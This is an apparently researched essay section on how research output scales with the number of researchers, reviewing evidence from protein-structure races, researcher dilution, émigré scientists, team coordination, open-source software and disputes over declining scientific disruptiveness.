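### Races to solve protein structures

Structural biology offers the clearest measurements of duplication, because two teams that determine the shape of the same protein are looking for the same answer. Journals require teams to upload the structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish. The archive keeps it secret until publication, usually for two to six months. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the upload and release dates to find races, which they defined as cases where a second team uploaded its structure before the archive released the first team's. The second team had therefore finished its work and could not have copied the first. Hill and Stein treated two proteins as the same if their amino acid sequences were at least 50% similar.

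In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, uploaded the structure of an enzyme complex to an archive on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University uploaded the same structure a week later. The archive released the Irvine structure in June and the Leiden structure in August. The Leiden team wrote in its paper that the two results were essentially identical.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in the archive, or about 5%. Each race had one winner, so 1,668 projects, or 2.5%, came second or later. In a survey, 822 structural biologists estimated the risk of losing a race between submission and publication at 27% on average, but the rate in the archive was about 3%.

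These figures give a rough value of λ under the random-choice model. If 5% of teams share their problem with another team, doubling the number of teams should produce about 1.95 times as many distinct structures, which means a λ of 0.96. About a third of teams would have to share their problem for λ to be 0.75, and about 85% for it to be 0.2. Duplication of finished work therefore seems far too rare to make λ low by itself, at least in this field.

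The true overlap is larger than 5%, because these races include only teams that had nearly finished. A team that abandons its project after a competitor publishes may never upload anything. In other fields, two studies can partly overlap without having the same result. But overlap would have to be more than six times as common as the late races to reduce λ to 0.75.

Competition also does harm beyond duplicating projects. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive from features scientists could observe in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be part of a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished them more than two months sooner, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

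Promising proteins might simply be harder to study, so Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that are tasked with covering many kinds of protein and care less about publishing first. In these groups, quality fell less steeply as a protein's promise rose, which suggests that competition causes much of the drop in quality. Later teams usually produced a better structure, but they generally had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. If more researchers make races more common, counting duplicated projects understates how far λ falls.

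### When duplication is useful

Some duplication is worth paying for. Merton objected to research funders who tried to eliminate "wasteful duplication" because historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. A funder who supports only one team may get no solution.

Suppose each team independently has a 20% chance of solving a problem within five years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67% with five teams, 89% with ten and 99% with twenty. The second five are well worth funding if the problem is important, but the last ten add little. If each team's chance is only 1%, going from ten teams to twenty almost doubles the chance of success, from 9.6% to 18.2%. Parallel work is therefore least wasteful when the problem is very hard. Merton asked how to calculate the best amount of redundancy for different kinds of problems, but did not claim to have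 an answer.

He also pointed out that scientists often overlook a published discovery, and that a second publication makes others more likely to notice and use it. Repeated discovery can also confirm a result, although scientists have sometimes made the same mistake independently.

### Statistical estimates of λ

Economists usually estimate λ by comparing research effort with measured output across countries, industries or years. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined such estimates in a meta-analysis and found an average of about 0.2. Taken literally, this means doubling research effort speeds up progress by only about 15%.

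This number may differ from λ for researchers. The underlying studies measure research effort in different ways, and some use the size of the population. The estimates are higher when studies measure labour, which is the closest match to the number of researchers. Sequeira and Neves also found signs of publication bias. If some results are more likely to be published than others, the average published estimate can differ from the average of all the estimates economists have made.

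Estimates are also higher in studies that use instrumental variables, a method that considers only changes in research effort with an outside cause, such as a change in tax law. Random errors in the data on research effort can make ordinary estimates too low, because changes that exist only in the data don't affect output. A good instrument removes this problem. Timing is another difficulty, because if research takes five years to produce a patent, comparing this year's researchers with this year's patents will miss much of their contribution.

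The equations may also attribute part of the effect of current research to existing knowledge, which would make both λ and β too small. Past research created the existing stock of knowledge, and countries that did a lot of research in the past usually still do, so the two effects are hard to separate in a regression. A companion study, *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018), found that new knowledge rises almost in proportion to the existing stock, with an average elasticity slightly below 1. In the idea production function, that corresponds to a β only slightly above 0, or very little depletion, whereas Bloom and colleagues estimate a β above 3 for the American economy. Misattribution may explain part of this gap. The choice of output may also contribute, since many of the studies in that average count patents while Bloom and colleagues use productivity.

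Erdil and colleagues show how severe this problem is in the American data that Bloom and colleagues used. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose fairly steadily between 1948 and 2014, with a correlation of 0.974. A correlation of ρ reduces the number of observations useful for separating λ from β to 1 − ρ² of the total. Here that fraction is about 5%, so 67 years of data provide about three useful observations.

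When Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation anyway, they estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, which is compatible with both zero and values above 2. By assuming that λ is positive, they could estimate the ratio r much more precisely, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. Bloom and colleagues avoided the problem by setting λ to 1 in their main calculations.

The chess program Stockfish gives a more precise estimate, because its research effort rose and fell more independently of its progress. For the years 2013 to 2024, Erdil and colleagues estimated a λ of 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08, and a β of 0.48. But they measured effort by the number of tests that the project's main testing platform completed each day. More tests require more computing power, but not necessarily more people contributing ideas. Developers may also run more tests when they have a promising idea,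 in which case effort is partly a result of progress as well as a cause of it. The estimate is good evidence of diminishing returns to testing in one program, but weaker evidence about scientists.

### The values forecasters use

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They assume a λ of 0.75, which is a reasonable guess, though no study has measured it. This value is well above the average in the meta-analysis and the estimate for Stockfish, and below what the rate of duplicated protein structures suggests. The American data cannot rule it out.

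The value of λ greatly affects how much effort a given speedup requires. Ignoring depletion, making progress ten times as fast takes 10 times the research effort if λ is 1, about 22 times if it is 0.75, 100 times if it is 0.5, and 100,000 times if it is 0.2. If AI research effort grew tenfold every year, it would reach 22 times its starting level after 16 months and 100,000 times after five years. A low λ would then delay the speedup but not prevent it, provided that effort kept growing at that rate and λ stayed the same.

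The random-choice model gives a reason to doubt that λ would stay the same as the number of researchers grows. If doubling the number of researchers in that model corresponds to a λ of 0.75, they were already solving 32% of the open problems before the doubling. Adding more researchers could then speed up progress at most about threefold, even if no step had to wait for an earlier one. For a tenfold speedup, the additional researchers would have to find new problems worth solving as well as work on the existing ones.

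## Who is added when the profession grows

If the people best suited to research enter it first, each expansion of the profession brings in less able people and lowers average ability. Headcount then overstates the growth of research effort. Economists call this dilution a composition effect. The models of duplicated work don't account for it because they treat scientists as interchangeable.

Suppose a field's first hundred researchers contribute 10 units of effort each. The next hundred, who would have chosen other careers if research jobs had been scarcer, contribute 6 each. Headcount doubles, but effort rises only from 1,000 units to 1,600. If nobody's work overlaps, so that λ is 1, progress becomes 1.6 times as fast, and an economist who counted heads would wrongly estimate λ as 0.68. If λ is instead 0.75, progress becomes 1.42 times as fast, compared with 1.68 times if the newcomers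 were as able as the first hundred.

Dilution is large only if researchers differ greatly in ability and the most able enter first. There is much more evidence for the differences in ability than for the order of entry.

### How unequal scientific output is

In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926), Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. About 61% of authors publish only once.

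Price proposed a stronger rule in *Little Science, Big Science*, that in a field of N authors, √N of them write half the papers. Ten authors would write half the papers in a field of a hundred, and a hundred would write half in a field of ten thousand. Price inferred that the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the total. If only the good ones mattered, dilution alone would reduce the return to headcount as much as a λ of 0.5 would.

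Whether Price's law follows from Lotka's depends on how much the most prolific authors write. If a field with 100 one-paper authors follows Lotka's law exactly and nobody writes more than ten papers, it has about 155 authors, and the top 12 write 28% of the papers. If the maximum is a hundred papers instead, the field has about 163 authors, and the top 13 write 51%, close to the half that Price's law predicts. But with a hundred times as many authors and the same distribution, the top 128 write only 16%. Price's law can therefore hold at every size only if output becomes more concentrated as a field grows.

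Later tests have favoured Lotka's law over Price's. Miranda Pao (1986), in *An Empirical Examination of Lotka's Law*, found that most of the author groups she examined fitted Lotka's law if the exponent could differ from 2. Paul Nicholls (1988), in *Price's Square Root Law*, found that Price's rule fitted real data poorly. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) reports that inequality in output among university faculty has fallen over time, possibly because more institutions have shifted their focus from teaching to research.

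If a field doubles and Lotka's proportions stay the same, it has twice as many prolific authors and twice as many papers, so unequal output alone does not imply dilution. Dilution requires newcomers to be worse than the people already there, and publication counts give little sign of that. *A Population Model for the Academic Ecosystem* (2015) reports that the average newcomer publishes about one paper, and that this figure has stayed fairly constant over the years. Such counts ignore the quality of the paper and the number of co-authors, so they could miss a real decline.

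People also leave research, which partly offsets dilution. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that more able authors have longer publishing careers. A profession that admits many weak researchers will therefore lose many of them.

### Inferring ability from earnings

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, infer researchers' ability from their pay rather than by counting papers. They define researchers as people in science, engineering or related occupations who say research or development is their main activity. They use a survey of American graduates to find what share of each occupation meets this definition, and census data to extend the series back to 1960.

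The first evidence comes from people who change jobs. Someone who moves between research and other work was probably close to the boundary between them, so movers show what the marginal researcher is like. In the survey, people who stayed in research between 2013 and 2015 earned about 6% more than those who moved in or out. The movers earned about 17% more than graduates who stayed in other jobs. The marginal researcher therefore seems to be slightly less able than the average researcher.

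If a growing profession keeps its most able members and adds weaker ones, pay within it should become more unequal. Pay did become more unequal between 1960 and 2017, among both researchers and other graduates.

Ekerdt and Wu then built a model in which people differ in a general ability that is useful in any graduate job, and in separate abilities for research and for other graduate work. People decide whether to go to university and then whether to do research. They chose the distribution of abilities that best reproduced the observed numbers of workers, the pay of movers and the growing spread of earnings. Ekerdt and Wu held this distribution fixed over time, so average ability among researchers could change only because different people chose research.

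In the 2024 draft, researchers' average ability fell by 48.9% between 1960 and 2017. The expansion of universities caused almost all of the fall. Graduates rose from about 10% of the labour force to 37%, so the typical graduate became less exceptional. The share of graduates who did research fell from 5.6% to 3.7%, which slightly raised researchers' average ability.

The American Economic Review's *Forthcoming Articles* page now lists the paper. In a July 2026 appendix to the published version, Ekerdt and Wu put the fall at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. The draft described a threefold rise in researchers' share of the workforce since the 1960s, but its own series rose only 2.3-fold, from 0.6% to 1.4%. Figures for separate demographic groups in the new appendix imply a nearly threefold rise, from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

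If the number of researchers rose sixfold, as the draft reports, and their average ability halved, research effort rose only threefold. Bloom and colleagues tried to allow for ability by dividing research spending by the average graduate wage. Ekerdt and Wu point out that when the average graduate becomes less able, this wage falls relative to the price of a unit of ability. Dividing by it therefore gives a number close to the headcount, which doesn't correct for the fall in average ability.

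### What the estimate assumes about wages

The result depends on the assumption that selection by ability caused the entire increase in the spread of graduates' earnings. Pay could also have become more unequal because technology or changes in pay-setting increased the rewards for the same differences in ability. Earnings also became more unequal, though by less, among workers without degrees, who cannot have diluted the pool of researchers as universities expanded. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge the assumption but argue that subtracting the change among workers without degrees could seriously understate the decline, because much of that change seems specific to those workers' jobs.

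The estimate is sensitive to this choice. Calculations in the appendix imply that if selection caused 10% less of the increase in spread among both researchers and other graduates, the estimated fall in ability would shrink by about 15%, to roughly 45%. That calculation is reliable only for small changes, but it suggests the fall would be far smaller if selection caused only half the increase.

The size of the estimated fall also depends on the period studied. When Ekerdt and Wu start in 1970, the first year with consistent data on birthplace, their baseline estimate is 37.6%. The estimate is 31.7% if they attribute all differences between immigrants and people born in the United States to ability. They consider this an extreme case, because it implies that the average immigrant has more research ability than about 95% of American-born workers.

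Some evidence for dilution does not depend on wages. The appendix compares test scores in two surveys of young Americans that began in 1979 and 1997. In the later survey, people who became scientists and engineers had lower and more widely spread scores, while the scores of other workers showed no such change. Inventors who obtained their first patent in the 2010s also received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year each patent was granted. Ekerdt and Wu note that the later inventors may have had less useful experience rather than less ability, for example because they had more to learn before they could invent anything. This evidence does not confirm that ability halved, but it makes it unlikely that changes in wages explain the whole decline.

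### Why dilution ends and depletion does not

Dilution depends on the share of the population that does research. Suppose a country's population doubles and the share of its workers who do research stays at 2%. The new researchers come from the same part of the ability distribution as the old ones, so average ability stays the same. Duplication may still increase because it depends on the number of researchers, and depletion continues as long as researchers make discoveries.

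The share of workers in research cannot rise forever, so Ekerdt and Wu call dilution transitional. When the share stops rising, average ability stops falling, but it does not recover. A company that adds copies of one AI model avoids dilution because every copy is equally able.

Predictions of long-run growth depend on whether research effort is measured by headcount alone or adjusted for researchers' ability. In steady growth with a λ of 1, β is the growth rate of research effort divided by that of technology. Ekerdt and Wu take headcount growth of 2.6% a year and productivity growth of 1.5%, which gives a β of about 1.72 if headcount is the measure of effort. But average ability fell by about 1.2% a year, so effort grew by only 1.4% a year and β is about 0.93.

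Once researchers' share of the workforce is constant, research effort grows only as fast as the population, and technology grows at the rate of population growth divided by β. With population growth of 1% a year, the model predicts technological growth of 0.58% a year without dilution and 1.08% with it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

This multiple is less certain than the fall in ability. Growth of 2.6% a year would increase the number of researchers little more than fourfold between 1960 and 2017, but the same draft reports a sixfold increase. That requires growth of about 3.1% a year, which lowers the multiple to 1.6. Ekerdt and Wu wrote in an earlier draft, from May 2024, that predicted growth more than doubled. The abstract of the latest version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* mentions "substantial upward revisions" without giving a number.

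The same uncertainty affects the returns to research, r, which is 1/β here. In the draft's calculation, removing dilution raises r from 0.58 to 1.08, just above Epoch AI's threshold of 1 for runaway progress. With a sixfold increase in researchers, r rises only to about 0.76. Since a λ below 1 would also change these figures, we cannot tell from the American record which side of the threshold the economy is on.

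### Sudden arrivals and dismissals

When a profession grows gradually, it is hard to tell whether new researchers caused progress or promising discoveries attracted new researchers. Political upheavals have occasionally moved many scientists at once for reasons that had little to do with their research.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand of its mathematicians emigrated, and over three hundred of them settled in the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the effects in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Soviet mathematicians had worked in relative isolation and specialised in different subjects from American mathematicians, so Borjas and Doran could compare Americans whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet work with those whose research hardly did, before and after 1992.

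The Americans in the overlapping fields published less after the Soviets arrived. They were also more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing, and less likely to write a highly cited paper. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the influx greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

This is weaker evidence of crowding out, and of a λ close to zero, than it first appears, because universities did not create many more professorships for the new arrivals and journals had limited space. If a department hires a Soviet mathematician instead of an American, the number of working researchers stays the same, so the episode is only partly a test of what more researchers achieve. Counting papers would also miss much of the benefit if the Soviet papers contained ideas that Americans would not have had for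 years.

The arrival of chemists from Nazi Germany had a very different effect. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger, 2014) compared US patents in the émigré chemists' research fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. But émigrés might have moved to the United States because their fields were already growing there. The researchers therefore also used the fields of all the chemists the Nazis had dismissed to predict which fields émigrés would affect, and again found a substantial increase.

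Most of the increase came from inventors who were new to these fields, while those already working in them did not become more productive. The émigrés seem to have brought knowledge that gave others new problems to work on, rather than crowding them out. But some of the new inventors may have come from other areas of chemistry. If patenting fell there as a result, the 31% overstates the gain to American chemistry as a whole.

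The reverse happened in Germany, where the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome academics in 1933. More than a thousand lost their posts. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while many other departments lost nobody. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2012) compared physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs in departments that had dismissals with those in departments that had none. Scientists who lost colleagues, even outstanding ones, became neither more nor less productive.

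The dismissals should have helped the scientists who stayed if department colleagues mainly got in each other's way, and harmed them if colleagues mainly inspired each other. Neither effect appeared, which suggests that a department's output is roughly the sum of what its members produce, or a λ close to 1 within the department. We can't infer λ for a whole field from this, because many of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad, where they could still duplicate or stimulate the research of those who stayed.

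The departments did suffer. Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted for decades. The destruction of 10% of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and departments eventually recovered. Dismissing leading scientists did the most damage, as one would expect if ability is as unequal as Lotka's figures suggest.

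The émigrés and the dismissed professors were established scientists, some among the best in the world, so their movements are weak evidence about who enters research when a government funds more places. Denmark's expansion of its doctoral programmes after 2002 is closer to that case. Ekerdt and Wu cite a study by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, which found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially when the programmes expanded. This supports the idea that expansion lowers average ability, but a lower average IQ does not show how many discoveries the additional students made.

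## Longer training, larger teams and crowded fields

Even if new researchers are as able as their predecessors, each may achieve less because they must learn more before they can add anything new. Economists call this the burden of knowledge. It differs from the depletion of easy discoveries, since good problems could be as plentiful as ever and still take longer to reach.

Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, looked for signs of this burden among inventors with US patents. He reasoned that people who face more knowledge can either study for longer or master a narrower subject, and that narrow specialists have to work in teams. One of his examples is the microprocessor, which needed three people. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. The only person in the world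 who did was probably Federico Faggin.

### Older and narrower inventors

The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999, with increases in all 36 technological categories that Benjamin Jones examined. The average age at first invention increased by 0.66 years per decade. Jones measured specialisation by how often inventors switched fields between consecutive patents, and found that specialisation increased by about 6% per decade.

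The evidence on age is the weakest of the three. Benjamin Jones took birth dates from a public website, which gave a unique match for only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and he warns that the matched inventors are not a random sample. To avoid mistaking experienced inventors for beginners, he included only people who first appeared in the data between the ages of 25 and 35. This probably understates the increase, because it leaves out anyone who started later. The specialisation figure covers only people who invented alone.

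These trends could have other causes. Cheaper communication makes large teams easier to run, for example, and a harder job market could delay a first patent. Benjamin Jones therefore also compared fields. To measure how much knowledge lay behind each patent, he counted the patents it cited, the patents those had cited, and so on. Patents with more predecessors had larger teams. Lone inventors in such areas also changed fields less often, which cheaper communication alone would not explain.

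Age did not follow the same pattern. In 31 of the 36 categories, inventors obtained their first patent at an average age of 29, whether they worked on furniture or organic compounds. This seems to count against the theory, since chemists should need more training than furniture designers. Benjamin Jones explains it with a model in which people choose their field as well as how long they study. They avoid fields that offer less income for the same effort, which evens out incomes until the same amount of education is worthwhile in every field. The amount of education a person needs in the model depends on the breadth of their expertise multiplied by the depth of knowledge in the field. If one field is twice as deep as another, its inventors study for just as long but learn half as broad a subject. The explanation is coherent, but Jones designed the model to account for these facts, so its fit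 is not independent evidence.

Longer training by itself reduces research output only slightly, since starting 0.66 years later shortens a 35-year career by about 2%. Larger teams could matter more. If inventors put their names on as many patents each year as before, the rise in team size between 1975 and 1999 reduces the number of patents per inventor by 26%. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the American economy falls by roughly 5% a year, which would add up to a fall of about 70% over the same 24 years. The burden of knowledge can therefore explain much of the decline only if narrower expertise also makes people's ideas less valuable.

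In the idea production function, this burden is part of the depletion exponent β, and Benjamin Jones describes its effect on growth as similar to fishing out. The burden grows with accumulated knowledge, so doubling the number of researchers tomorrow would lengthen training only later, once they had produced more knowledge to learn.

### Why large teams lose time

Specialists who depend on each other have to coordinate. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs, twenty form 190 and a hundred form 4,950. Frederick Brooks used this argument about software projects in *The Mythical Man-Month*. According to Brooks's law, adding people to a late project makes it later.

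Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it coordinating with each colleague. A team of n people then has n × (40 − 0.5 × (n − 1)) hours left for other work. Ten people have 355 hours and twenty have 610, or 1.72 times as many. Forty people have 820 hours, 1.34 times as many as twenty, and no team of any size has more. Eighty people have 40 hours between them. Coordination can therefore make additional researchers reduce a team's output, whereas duplicated work can at worst make them add nothing to it.

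Few organisations require everyone to talk to everyone. If a hundred people form ten groups of ten, and only the group leaders coordinate across groups, the number of pairs who need to talk falls from 4,950 to 495. This works when the groups' tasks rarely affect each other. Brooks recommended "surgical teams", in which a few specialists make most of the changes and everyone else supports them. A scientific field consists mostly of separate teams, so coordination limits the size of a team more than the size of a field. Coordination reduces λ for the field mainly when a problem is too large for a small team, and the same applies to groups of AI agents.

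### Two opposite results from open-source software

Open-source projects are convenient for measuring how team size affects output, because public archives record every change and who made it. Two groups at ETH Zurich used such records and came to opposite conclusions. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, found that output grows faster than the number of developers. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) found that output per developer falls as teams grow. They linked the decline to coordination, because it was largest in projects where developers increasingly had to build on each other's changes as the team grew.

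| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 164, mostly with fewer than 50 contributors | 58, all with more than 50 contributors |
| Who counts as the team | developers active in the same five days | everyone active in the past 295 days |
| Output | number of changes in five days | size of the edits in seven days |
| Output after the team doubles | about 2.5 times | about 1.1 times |

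The last row is calculated from the exponents. Sornette and colleagues estimate that output grows as the number of developers to the power 4/3, so doubling the number of developers multiplies output by 2^(4/3), or about 2.5. In the other study, output per team member falls as team size to the power −0.86, so total output grows only as team size to the power 0.14. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, replied that the results may not contradict each other, because the first study had also found exponents of around 1 or less when more than 30 to 50 developers were active.

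In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) tested this explanation by applying each group's method to the other's projects. If the choice of projects caused the disagreement, the results should have switched. But Sornette and colleagues' method still gave superlinear growth (more than in proportion to team size) in 55 of the 58 large projects, and Scholtes and colleagues' method still gave sublinear growth in 130 of 159 projects from the other sample. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the methods.

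Gut and Goldman found a bias in both studies. Sornette and colleagues seem to have left out periods in which team size had no statistically clear effect on output, which removed many low exponents. Including those periods raised the number of sublinear projects from 4 to 30, out of 206. Scholtes and colleagues included the first days of each project, when one or two people often upload code they wrote earlier, which makes very small teams look extraordinarily productive. Without the first 330 days, the number of superlinear projects under their method rose from 29 to 76. When Gut and Goldman applied both original methods to all the projects, the two methods' shares of superlinear projects differed by 85 percentage points. Correcting both biases reduced the difference to 49 points.

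Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the definition of a team. A project with many occasional contributors has a large team by the 295-day definition, even if most are inactive in a typical week. Counting only active developers has the opposite problem. In the week before a release, more people take part and each works harder, so output rises faster than the number of developers even if nobody makes anyone else more productive.

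Sornette and colleagues suggest another explanation that doesn't depend on cooperation. A few developers make most of the contributions, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If the share of developers with more than r contributions falls as 1/r^μ, and μ is below 1, the total from c developers grows roughly as c^(1/μ). A μ of 0.75 gives the observed exponent of 4/3. But nobody can write an unlimited amount of code, so this effect must weaken in large groups.

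A later study by Gote and colleagues, which Gut and Goldman summarise, sorted projects by size. It found that adding people slightly raised productivity in teams of fewer than 20 and lowered it in larger ones. Productivity was also lower where developers edited someone else's code more often. This is the most plausible account of the evidence, although all these studies measure how much code people changed, not how useful the changes were.

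### Small teams and disruptive work

Citations provide a way to ask whether large scientific teams do a different kind of work. The disruption index, or CD index, compares later papers that cite a given paper with those that cite its references:

**CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)**

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score near 1 means that later authors no longer cite the older work, which suggests that the paper replaced it. A score near −1 means that they cite the paper together with the older work, as they would if the paper developed existing ideas.

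Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans reported in *Nature* in 2019 that small teams tend to disrupt science and technology, while large teams tend to develop them. If so, growing teams could slow major advances even as the number of papers rises. But a team's size also depends on its task. Physicists who test an established theory with a particle accelerator need hundreds of colleagues, and they would not come up with disruptive ideas just because they were divided into smaller teams. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) re-examined the relationship between team size and disruption and reported discrepancies with the earlier findings. The relationship is therefore weak evidence that smaller teams would make science advance faster.

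### Attention in crowded fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that when a field publishes a great many papers, new ideas are more likely to go unnoticed and so contribute little. Overloaded readers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, which gives authors a reason to stay close to those papers. New ideas also compete with each other, which Chu and Evans illustrate by comparing a field to a pile of sand. If grains fall slowly, a single one can start an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, many small slides interrupt each other.

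"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, measuring a field's size by the number of papers it published each year. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half of papers fell from 43.7% to about 20%.

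The leading papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each field and calculated the correlation between one year's ranking and the next, where 1 would mean an identical order. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer.

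They also found that papers in larger fields were less disruptive. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Papers a year in the field | Share with a disruption index above 0 | Share among the most disruptive 5% | Number among the most disruptive 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A hundred times as many papers therefore come with about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If we measure research effort by the number of papers and progress by the number of highly disruptive ones, λ is about 0.6 between the first two rows and 0.2 between the last two. The comparison is only suggestive, because it is between different fields and years and doesn't show what happens when one field suddenly grows. The index may also move towards zero automatically as a field grows, because more papers mean more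 citations to a paper's references, which increases R.

Fields usually grow as they age, so age rather than size could explain these patterns. A young field may try many approaches before it finds a productive one, which then attracts more researchers. In that case, a stable list of leading papers would be a sign of success. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, concede that they cannot rule this out directly. After they controlled for the calendar year and for lasting differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers still raised the correlation between successive top-50 lists by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold increase would raise it by 0.18, compared with the 0.49 difference between small and large fields before the adjustment. Field size seems to matter, but much less than the unadjusted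 comparison suggests.

Stronger evidence comes from following individual authors. In electrical and electronic engineering, a citation by the same author was about 2 percentage points more likely to go to one of the top 0.1% of papers when the field was ten times as large. New researchers with different habits cannot explain this shift. But it does not show that progress slowed, because researchers may follow new work closely within a narrower specialty and cite the famous papers out of convention. Chu and Evans acknowledge the argument that progress now happens within smaller subfields, which they could not identify in their data.

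If crowding hides good ideas, it lowers λ in a different way from duplication, because a result can go unused even when nobody else has produced it. Some of that loss may be temporary, since later researchers can rediscover a neglected paper.

### Whether science has become less disruptive

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the disruption index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reported in *Nature* that average disruptiveness had declined for decades in every major field. Newspapers around the world covered the result as evidence that science was slowing down.

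Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, objected that the decline came largely from missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. The 2023 data contained 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with that score, but a fault in the plotting software hid them from the charts of the score distribution. Holst and colleagues inspected 100 papers and 100 patents that had this score and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work.

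A small number of such errors can create a large trend. Suppose correctly recorded papers always average 0.02 on the index. If 10% of the papers in an early year wrongly score 1, the average for that year is 0.118. If only 2% do so in a later year, the average is 0.04. Measured disruptiveness would fall by two-thirds just because record-keeping improved. When Holst and colleagues removed all works with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

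In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that the critics had drawn their sample from a worse database. The original study mainly used Web of Science, a commercial database, and counted only research articles. The critics relied partly on a free alternative, SciSciNet, in which works without references were about three times as common. A fifth of the critics' entries that Park and colleagues could check against another database were not research. They included editorials and obituaries, and a search of titles found 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had inspected, 48 were also in Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

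Park and colleagues then applied the critics' statistical model, which adjusts separately for works without references, to the original data. The predicted index for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. For comparison, the average paper scores 0.040 and the average Nobel-winning paper 0.131.

Neither correction is perfect. Removing every paper with a score of 1 also removes any that did make older work obsolete, so it can hide a real decline. Adjusting for papers with no recorded references does not correct the scores of papers that are missing only some of them. Those gaps also tend to raise the index, because they reduce the chance of finding a later paper that cites both the original paper and one of its references. If such gaps were more common in old records, part of the remaining decline would still be an error.

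A separate problem is that as papers multiply and reference lists lengthen, a later author becomes more likely to cite at least one of a paper's predecessors, which increases B and lowers the index. Petersen and colleagues argue that this citation inflation explains the decline. According to *The Economist*, they found that disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015. Park and colleagues object that the study begins in 1995, after the steepest part of the decline, and leaves out papers with fewer than ten references.

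*Nature* published a comment by the critics, Holst and colleagues, and a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk on 12 August 2026. By then, the critics had softened their paper's title to say that data errors "can partially drive" the measured decline. Their university, VUB in Brussels, still reports that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but adds that this does not mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. Park's business school, INSEAD, says the decline remains large even under the critics' own model. The exchange did not settle the dispute, but it left the original curve of average scores unreliable as a measure of how much disruptiveness fell.

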